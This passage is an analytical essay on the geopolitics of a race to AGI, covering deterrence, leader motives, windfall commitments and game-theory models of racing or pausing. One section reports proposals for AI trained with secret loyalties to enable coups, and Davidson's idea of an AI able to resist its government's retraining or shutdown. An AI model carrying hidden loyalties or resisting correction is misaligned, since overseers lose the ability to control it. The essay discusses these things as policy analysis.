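Exercises that RAND ran with participants advising the American government also suggest that beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. This is weak evidence about real governments, because participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of starting a war.

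Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because their costs are obvious. A July 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues has a similarly optimistic title, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Small, secret attacks are harder to deter, so sabotage of a training run seems much more likely than a missile strike. Sabotage could still lead to a larger war if the victim found out who was responsible.

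A state that got AGI first might itself attack the projects behind it to preserve its advantage, so trailing powers can't assume they will be safe if they leave the leader alone.

### Who has these options

China and Russia can threaten nuclear retaliation, and they could also do serious damage to an AI project. Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons too, but most have much smaller forces, and some depend on fewer kinds of weapon. Britain keeps all its nuclear missiles on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten it more than a country that also has mobile launchers.

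More countries could attempt a cyberattack, since some forms of sabotage are cheap. But a country without nuclear weapons would have little protection if the leader traced the attack and retaliated. Many American allies, including Japan and South Korea, rely on American nuclear weapons for protection and couldn't use them to deter the United States if it were the leader.

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment can withhold them to slow the leader's project without attacking anyone, but only until the leader has enough chips or can replace what they withhold. If these countries depend on the leader for their defence, the leader could threaten to withdraw its protection in response.

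Most countries have no nuclear weapons, control no indispensable part of the chip supply chain, and have little hope of sabotaging a superpower's AI project without suffering worse in return. If the leader gained the power to dominate them, whether they stayed independent would depend on what it wanted and whether it kept its promises.

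## What would the leader want, and could it bind itself?

France could have conquered Luxembourg at almost any time since 1945, but it had little to gain, and its allies would have objected. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such objections. Its goals would matter much more than a strong state's do today, because little else would hold it back.

### Four kinds of leader

If superintelligence can defeat any army, a foreign project that is a few months behind is a serious threat. Even a leader that only wants to be safe would therefore have a reason to close or supervise every foreign AI project, and perhaps to take control of the world's most advanced chips. Such a leader would mostly be harmless to a country like Peru. Chinese people might also live much as before, but their government could no longer decide which technologies it owned. In *The Free World Must Prevail*,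 a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarian states could use superintelligence to conquer the world. Someone who believes this might want to keep the technology from those states permanently without wanting to rule them.

A leader that wants wealth needs customers and suppliers, at least at first. Its companies would sell AI abroad, and the buyers would learn from what they bought. Other countries would probably fare best behind this kind of leader, as long as they own things it can't easily make. Once robots could make almost everything, those countries might have only land, minerals and sunlight left to sell. A leader with overwhelming force could buy these or take them.

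A leader that wants to spread an ideology wants other people to live differently, so money wouldn't satisfy it. It might be generous to countries that already agree with it and ruthless to the rest. A leader that wants to act on old grievances would target fewer countries. Taiwan, for example, has more to fear from a Chinese lead than Brazil does. Most countries might have nothing to fear, but one that holds territory the leader claims could be in great danger however much it offered to pay.

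The fourth kind is a small group that has seized the leading state with AI's help. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey the plotters, and officials have to keep the ministries running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of the soldiers and officials. They describe three ways to get there:

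- A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the government and the army later adopt.
- A few people could have sole use of much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

Such a group would probably be worse for trailing countries than the government it replaced, since people who stage coups usually want power more than most people do. Forethought adds that the group could have obedient AIs run the government and much of the economy, which would make it easier to stop technology from spreading abroad. The group would also have little reason to keep the previous government's promises. But a new dictator might care mainly about staying in power at home, and leave distant countries alone as long as they didn't shelter his opponents.

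Real governments mix these motives, and an election can change the mixture. A country deciding how much to fear a leader therefore has to think about the leader's future governments as well as its present one.

### Would generosity be cheap?

One hopeful argument is that the leader's goals hardly matter for other countries' incomes, because even a slightly kind leader could make everyone rich. Suppose world output is now 100, of which the leader produces 25 and all other countries 75. AI then raises world output a thousandfold, to 100,000, and the leader produces all of it. If it gives away 1%, the other countries receive 1,000, more than 13 times what they used to produce. The leader keeps 99,000, nearly 4,000 times its old output.

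In general, if world output grows by a factor of G and the other countries used to produce a share s of it, the leader has to give away a fraction s/G to leave them as rich as before. With s = 0.75, the results are:

| Growth of world output | Gift that restores the others' old income | Others' income if the leader gives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 37.5% | 3% of the old level |
| 10 times | 7.5% | 13% of the old level |
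| 100 times | 0.75% | 1.3 times the old level |
| 1,000 times | 0.075% | 13 times the old level |

The argument therefore holds only if growth is explosive, which most economists don't expect. But without explosive growth, the other countries would probably still produce most of what they need, so they would depend much less on gifts.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how generous rich countries are. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income. At that rate the other countries in the example would receive about 330, more than four times their old output. But a low cost doesn't guarantee that a country will keep giving. The United States, long the largest donor, closed its aid agency in 2025, although aid had cost it less than a quarter of 1% of its income.

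Most current American proposals for sharing the wealth from AI would also benefit only Americans. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to tax AI companies by taking some of their shares, and President Trump has considered voluntary government stakes in them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* points out that both plans would leave out most of humanity. It also warns that a government that owned shares in AI companies would have a reason to protect their profits. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to which AI companies would donate shares, but according to the newsletter *Wind of change*, it would also pay its dividends to American citizens.

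A leader with no concern for foreigners would give nothing, however little it cost. A leader that wants ever more might not give much either. If a leader's satisfaction rises by one point each time its wealth grows tenfold, growing from 25 to 100,000 adds 3.6 points, and then giving away 1% lowers its satisfaction by only about 0.004 points. But if its satisfaction rises in direct proportion to its wealth, giving away 1% lowers its satisfaction by 1%, however rich it becomes. A leader that wanted to fill as much of space as possible with its own descendants might value wealth this way.

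If the leader wants obedience, it has a reason to keep others poor, or to pay them only while they comply. Generosity is also easy only after the race is over, because a leader that still fears a rival may need every chip it has.

Even a generous leader would not make other countries secure. In the example, they produce nothing and live on a yearly payment from a state that could stop it at any time. Suppose the leader elects a government every four years, and each government has a 5% chance of stopping the payments or attaching humiliating conditions. Over 40 years, the chance that at least one of the ten governments does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The recipients might be 13 times richer than today, but they would have to avoid offending the leader's politicians.

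Other countries would be safer if the leader gave them productive assets, such as robots, factories and AI of their own. But these could also produce weapons, so a leader that wanted security would be especially reluctant to part with them.

### What governments and companies say they want

Official statements are poor evidence about motives. In January 2026 White House economists described the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance", partly by "establishing global dominance through technology exports". A government that wanted wealth, security or obedience could have written this. The mention of exports at least suggests that the administration wants other countries to buy American AI, rather than to exclude them.

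Chinese officials talk more about sharing. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. But a country that is behind gains from sharing, whatever it would do if it were ahead. China is ahead in rare earths, and it has restricted exports of them during trade disputes with the United States.

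The companies say they don't want to dominate either. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

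A company's intentions may matter little, because its government can overrule or punish it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military access to its AI. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28.

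### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest historical precedent is the period from the summer of 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States didn't attack anyone with them after Nagasaki or use them to force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. Some people wanted it to do more. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it responded to the blockade by flying food and coal into the city.

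Some of this restraint came from weakness. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948. It would have had to deliver them by propeller aircraft, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American leaders never had a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody knows whether they would have resisted using one. Their restraint is still mildly encouraging, because they could have done more with the power they had.

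The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect all countries. No state could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

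The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the bombs and then work out the controls. It was already trying to build its own bomb, and under the Baruch Plan it would have had to stop and let in foreign inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two sides never agreed on it.

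The plan was generous compared with what a conqueror would have offered, but the trailing power had to take its risks first. The same problem would arise if a leader in AI asked a rival to close its projects in return for a later share of the benefits. The rival would immediately give up its chance of catching up, then have to hope that the leader kept its promise.

The United States didn't share the bomb with its closest ally either. British scientists had helped build it, and in September 1944 President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan. Roosevelt died the following April. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with other countries. Most of its members didn't know about the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A middle power that supports the leader in return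 for a promise could be left in Britain's position, but without the scientists and factories it would need to catch up alone.

### The Windfall Clause

Roosevelt's promise was secret and nobody could enforce it. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a public commitment with legal force. An AI company would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous, which roughly means more than 1% of world output. O'Keefe and his co-authors illustrate it with brackets like those of an income tax:

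| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. A company with profits equal to 20% of world output would owe about 6.8% of world output (0.9 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5), or roughly a third of its profits. If world output had grown to 100,000, this would be about 6,800, far more than the 1,000 in the earlier example.

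The best time to sign is while such profits still look unlikely. When the proposal appeared, no company had ever earned profits close to 1% of world output, so signing would have a very low expected cost and would make a company more popular with its staff, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that signing becomes less attractive once a company has a clear prospect of earning a windfall. No leading AI company is known to have signed.

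O'Keefe and his co-authors warn that investors might prefer companies that hadn't signed the clause, which would make it less likely that a public-spirited company won the race. The courts might also be unable to enforce the clause, because a company that owed such sums would be among the most powerful actors in the world. It could find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges. As partial remedies, they suggest giving the organisation that distributes the money a stake in the company, and access to any AI that could help the company in a lawsuit.

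The clause is also limited because it distributes profits but leaves control of the AI with the company. Even the stake that O'Keefe and his co-authors propose would carry no votes. They accept this criticism and leave the question of who should control advanced AI for later work. The clause could make people in trailing countries much richer, but their wealth would still depend on the company's permission.

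The government could also block the payments. Most of the money should probably go abroad, since most people live outside the leading country, but O'Keefe and his co-authors concede that political realities might prevent global distribution. A leading state could tax the windfall or forbid its company to send it to a rival.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

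If OpenAI kept the promise, the leader would have one fewer competitor and could be more careful. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. A company that didn't want to stop could estimate that chance at 45% and keep competing. The Charter has no rule for two rivals qualifying at once. The promise also has a drawback for countries without an AI industry, because a leader that absorbs its competitors' staff and chips gets further ahead of everyone else.

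It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, doesn't include the promise. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. He doesn't say whether the new principles replace the Charter. Desmarais takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

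OpenAI has changed other commitments as it grew. It changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually removed the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Its contract with Microsoft used to contain a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The two companies reportedly agreed to define AGI as the ability to make about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its "technology progress", and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

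This wasn't improper, since both parties to a contract can agree to change it. But it suggests that a company will often rewrite a promise about AGI before it takes effect, unless someone who benefits from the promise can object. No one can sue to enforce OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, because OpenAI made that promise to the world in general.

State officials can enforce some of OpenAI's other promises. When OpenAI restructured its business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important one to be that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, in decisions about safety and security. However, the attorneys general answer to two American states, and a foreign government that thought OpenAI had neglected the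 rest of humanity would have to persuade them to act.

### An AI that refuses to attack

All these commitments rely on people to enforce them, and a leader with superintelligence might be stronger than any court or foreign government. The second stage of Davidson's 2026 plan for middle powers, which Forethought published, would therefore build the commitment into the AI. At a minimum, the AI would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In an edited version, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, Davidson adds that the United States could also bind itself to keep sharing frontier AI and other technology.

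The hope is that the United States would give up only the ability to conquer countries it doesn't especially want to conquer. It could still protect itself and become as rich as it liked. In return, other countries would cooperate economically, leave its data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war. This reasoning works for a leader that wants security or wealth, but one that wanted obedience would be giving up its main goal. A group that had seized the state would probably remove the restriction as soon as it could.

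Davidson raises the most serious objection himself. For the commitment to be binding, the AI would have to be able to defeat any attempt by the United States to break it. The United States could try to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a more powerful one without the restriction, pass new laws, or send its army to destroy the data centres. It would therefore have to hand lasting military and political power to the AI, which Davidson thinks might seem insane to Americans.

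If the developers had got the AI's goals wrong, the result would be loss of control, because they would have deliberately given up the ability to correct it. One commenter on Davidson's post thought it pointless to accept any extra risk of a misaligned superintelligence just to give some nations a larger share of the future.

Other countries would also find the commitment very hard to verify. Inspectors might be able to check how the United States trained the AI, but that would only show what the AI would refuse to do. They would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AIs could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. A secret second model without the restriction would make the inspection worthless.

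Davidson suggests making the commitment temporary. The AI might refuse to help crush middle powers for two years, which could be long enough to get through a burst of progress in AI software. After that, he expects progress to depend more on chips, which would give countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan more leverage. The time limit would reduce the danger of a permanent mistake. But the commitment would protect the middle powers only if the leader still needed their chips and machines after two years, and the leader might have spent that time learning to make its own.

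A weaker version would let the United States retrain the AI but make doing so slow and hard to hide. Davidson thinks control would in practice pass to the AI gradually, and he wants middle powers to start with modest demands. They could ask to see the rules governing the AI models the American government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law. An AI that refused unlawful orders would be somewhat like an army that refused them. A determined government could replace the AI, but if that took several months and many people knew about it, other countries might have time to react.

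## How the fear of losing affects the choice to race or stop

A promise to treat the losers well could change how states behave long before anyone wins, because a state that expects to be conquered if it comes second has reason to take risks that it wouldn't take if it expected to live much as before. Several researchers have studied this effect with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models are very simple and their payoffs are assumptions, but researchers can use them to work out which beliefs about losing would lead a state to race.

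### Enmity and the leader's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

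A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Later models use the same quantity under the name "winner's advantage".

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − d, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by cutting corners if:

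s − d > s(1 − e), which means s > d/e

So the leader can afford safety of at most d/e, or full safety if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result. For a lead of 0.2 it gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader has the same lead in all three cases and wins every time. The cases differ only in how bad the follower thinks losing would be. The leader's own enmity doesn't appear in the derivation, so a leader that wouldn't much mind losing may still have to skimp on safety because its rival would mind losing.

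A selfish leader therefore has a reason to make its rival less afraid of losing. When the follower's enmity is 1, the leader's expected payoff is only 0.2, because the leader's hastily built AI will probably cause a disaster. The payoff rises to 1 if the enmity falls to 0.2. The leader could try to lower the follower's enmity with a credible promise of restraint, or with a pact like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

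### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that, counterintuitively, the race is often more dangerous when rivals know how far ahead or behind they are. They compared teams that know everyone's capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know no one's, including their own. A company may be in the last group even if it knows exactly how many chips and researchers it has, because it may not know how hard AGI is to build.

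In the model, chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. With two teams and a maximum of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks whenever their capabilities are close. More competitors usually make disaster more likely. With five teams, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 67%.

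In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so the weaker side sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in the score greatly raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves a team's chances more. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it helps, because a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

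Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of this buildup. But the danger came from building a large arsenal, which isn't the same as taking too few precautions with a new technology.

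Their account of the atomic bomb is closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily, and in 1945 went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the race becoming more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been enough to make it secretive and hasty.

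The United States and China know roughly where they stand in AI from published estimates such as Epoch AI's, although neither can see the other's unreleased models. If a lead of about seven months can't decide anything, this knowledge probably makes the race safer. But if superintelligence arrives suddenly and a few months settle who dominates, a lag that everyone knows is short is close to the most dangerous case in the model.

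A false belief that the race is decisive would affect behaviour in the same way as a true one, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about rapid progress. Their 2023 example, the excitement about language models, now looks like a poor one, but the warning doesn't depend on it.

They also examine what happens if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, as a second superintelligence might. Both sides then spend less on safety, because each has to share the benefit of its own care with its rival.

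### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

People who think an agreement to stop is hopeless often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they get heavier sentences than if both stay silent. A promise to stay silent is worthless here unless someone can punish the suspect who breaks it.

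In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers the stag if the other will help. A hunter who waits for the stag by himself goes hungry, so he will chase rabbits if he doubts his partner. If the hunters have enough confidence in each other, they will cooperate without the threat of punishment. The "trust dilemma" that Katzke and Futerman describe is a game of this kind.

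Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, worked out when each description is correct. In their model, two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of getting AGI first. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

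(0.5 − x) × (winner's payoff − loser's payoff) > shared cost

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and x is 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1.5, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the loser gets 6 instead, the gain falls to 1, which is less than the cost, and the race becomes a trust game. This happens because the countries have less to fear from each other, even though AI is just as dangerous as before.

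Trust is still necessary, because in this model a country should always accelerate if it expects its rival to. It will suffer the shared harm either way, and holding back would only reduce its chance of coming first. The outcome is therefore stable whether both countries hold back or both accelerate, and they could get stuck in the worse of the two.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until one of them gets AGI. They can threaten to punish a country that cheats by accelerating permanently. This threat is stronger when AGI is further away. If the chance of AGI is 10% in each round, the countries can expect ten rounds, so a country that cheats has a lot to lose. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only two. A pact should therefore be easier to keep now than when AGI is close.

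The threat also works only if countries can detect cheating and if they gain more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. The second condition may not hold, because companies that develop AI faster also earn money from it sooner. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root finds that repeated play makes their competition worse, as do new "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds shared risks that build up over time.

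### When a trailing state would pause

The RAND report treats the two countries as equals, so it can't show how the leader's incentives differ from those of the state behind it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, include this difference. They use four variables:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
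- **The winner's advantage (W)** is a number from 0 to 1. A state's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** is how bad a catastrophe would be. Its payoff is −C for both states.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** determines how often the weaker state wins by luck.

Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe (s = 1), or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins (s = 0.85). Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure based on surveys of AI researchers, but did not take it directly from any survey.

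*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, assumes that a team with maximum enmity considers defeat exactly as bad as disaster. In the model used here, the worst possible defeat is worth 0, but C allows a catastrophe to be much worse, since a state that dreads subjugation may still dread extinction more.

Depending on the four variables, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

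| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause, because a catastrophe would be too costly |
| **Preemption** | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more |
| **Trust** | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses, and the trailing state races to overtake it |

The trailing state's choice is the most important one here. If the leader pauses, the trailing state should pause too if:

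C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, not enmity as before. B is the boost a state gets from racing, (1 − s)/σ. P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Suppose the capability gap and the uncertainty are both 0.1. Then B is 1.5 and P is about 0.73. If both states pause, the trailing state has a 27% chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 62%. For W = 1, the formula gives 1/0.15 × 0.777 × 0.731 − 1, or about 2.8. The table shows how this threshold and two others change with W:

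| Winner's advantage (W) | Trailing state pauses if the leader pauses | Trailing state pauses even if the leader races | Leader pauses even if the trailing state races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C ≥ 2.8 | C ≥ 13.4 | C ≥ 4.3 |
| 0.7 | C ≥ 1.65 | C ≥ 9.1 | C ≥ 2.7 |
| 0.3 | C ≥ 0.14 | C ≥ 3.3 | C ≥ 0.6 |

A trailing state that expects to lose everything will join a pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than total defeat, by at least 2.8 times the difference between total defeat and victory. If it expects to keep most of what it values (W = 0.3), almost any catastrophe worse than total defeat is reason enough to pause. A government that considers extinction and total defeat equally bad (C = 0) will always race if it expects total defeat.

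The leader's behaviour makes about as much difference as the trailing state's fear. A trailing state that pauses alone has only an 8% chance of winning and still faces most of the danger from the leader's AI, so it would pause alone only if C were at least 13.4. The leader can lower this threshold to 2.8 by pausing, to 3.3 by convincing the trailing state that W is 0.3, or to 0.14 by doing both.

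### How the size of the lead matters

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a larger lead makes the race safer, but Roussel and colleagues find that it can make the race more dangerous. Suppose W is 1 and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.2. The leader will then pause, whatever its rival does, once C reaches about 1.4. But the C needed for the trailing state to follow rises from 2.8 to 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the states are in the Subversion world.

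The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out luck, so a follower that is far enough behind knows it can't win and stops trying. In the later model, the follower always has some chance of winning. With the larger gap, racing against a leader that has paused raises this chance from 12% to 38%. The result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models technology races between states, falls between these two. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

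Uncertainty makes a pause easier. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the trailing state's first threshold falls from 2.8 to 1.2, because racing improves its chances less. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about less decisive races. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ measures luck. A real chance that nobody could build it would affect the decision differently, since a state might then lose nothing by pausing.

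The model also uses the 15% risk that a racing state accepts to calculate how much speed the state gains. In reality, a careless project might gain hardly any speed, or a fast one might add little risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would bring a stable pause closer. Their evidence includes open letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. But a poll in which 43% of respondents worry about extinction doesn't show how any government would weigh that risk against losing to a rival. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which his successor revoked in January 2025. Two of the preprint's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This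 is a reason to be more careful with their reading of the trend, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

### Who wins after a pause?

For Roussel and colleagues, a pause doesn't end the race. Someone still wins, only more safely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, assumes instead that nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause, and this changes the answer. A state that breaks the pause wins with probability 1 − q and loses control of its AI with probability q. If victory is worth V and loss of control costs D, both measured from the situation in which nobody builds anything, the pause is stable if:

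qD > (1 − q)V, which means q > V/(V + D)

If loss of control is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk of it is enough to make the pause stable. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post is partly a reply to commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that the risk would have to be "well north of 50%". Ash pointed out that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to firing it. By the post's formula, the risk would have to be at least 50% only if loss of control is no worse than victory is good.

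The loser's payoff doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how much two states have to trust each other to stop. Suppose q is 20%, V is 1, D is 9, and each side has an equal chance of winning if both build. If defeat is worth 0, a state should pause as long as it sees at least a 29% chance that its rival will too. If defeat is worth −1, it needs to see a 44% chance, and if defeat is worth −5, a 71% chance. A state that is terrified of losing can therefore sincerely want both sides to pause and still race because it has moderate doubts about its rival.

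Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could too easily break out of it and reach superintelligence first. Better inspections would ease this fear, and so would anything that made losing less terrible.

The length of a pause determines which assumption about it is more realistic. The forum post's assumption would fit a permanent ban. But the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, for example, asks for a prohibition only until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public supports it. A trailing state would want to know who would be ahead when the prohibition ended. If it expected to lose then, the winner's advantage would matter again, as Roussel and colleagues assume.

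One commenter on the post objected that winning might be worth far more to the people deciding whether to race, since a superintelligence might save them from dying of old age. The post's author replied that government officials don't take this into account, though the heads of AI companies might. If so, an official and a chief executive could disagree about whether to stop even if they agreed on every probability.

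### Beliefs and actors outside the models

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states put the same value on C, but real governments may not. Suppose the leader puts C at 5 and the trailing state puts it at 1, with W = 1 and a gap of 0.1. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because 5 is above its threshold of 4.3. The trailing state races, because 1 is below its threshold of 2.8. The leader could try to persuade its rival that superintelligence is more dangerous than it thinks, but the rival might suspect a trick. The leader could also make defeat less frightening. If that lowered W to 0.5, the trailing state's threshold would fall to about 0.9, so it would pause even though it still put C at 1.

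In this model, each state chooses once, at the same time as its rival. It can't continue more carefully, pause for a month to see what the other side does, or finish its own AI after losing. It also has only one set of goals, whereas in reality an American president might value the next election above the country's long-term interests, and companies with their own interests do most of the work. The payoffs aren't measured, and nobody knows what values a Chinese or American leader would give W and C, so the direction of the effects is more credible than any particular threshold.

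Middle powers are not players in the two-state models, but their actions could still change the gap between the two states. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines to the leader, the gap would narrow. By the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose advantage shrank from 0.2 to 0.1 would have to halve its safety level, unless its rival had very little enmity. If the Netherlands instead refused to supply the trailing state, the gap would widen, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues that state would become less willing to join a pause.

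## One dominant power, several powers or a joint project

The Netherlands could widen or narrow the gap between the United States and China, but it has no realistic chance of winning the race. Like most countries, it can only try to influence what kind of world the race produces. One state might keep the best AI to itself, or several might have it. Countries might also build it together, or agree not to build it yet.

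### RAND's eight outcomes

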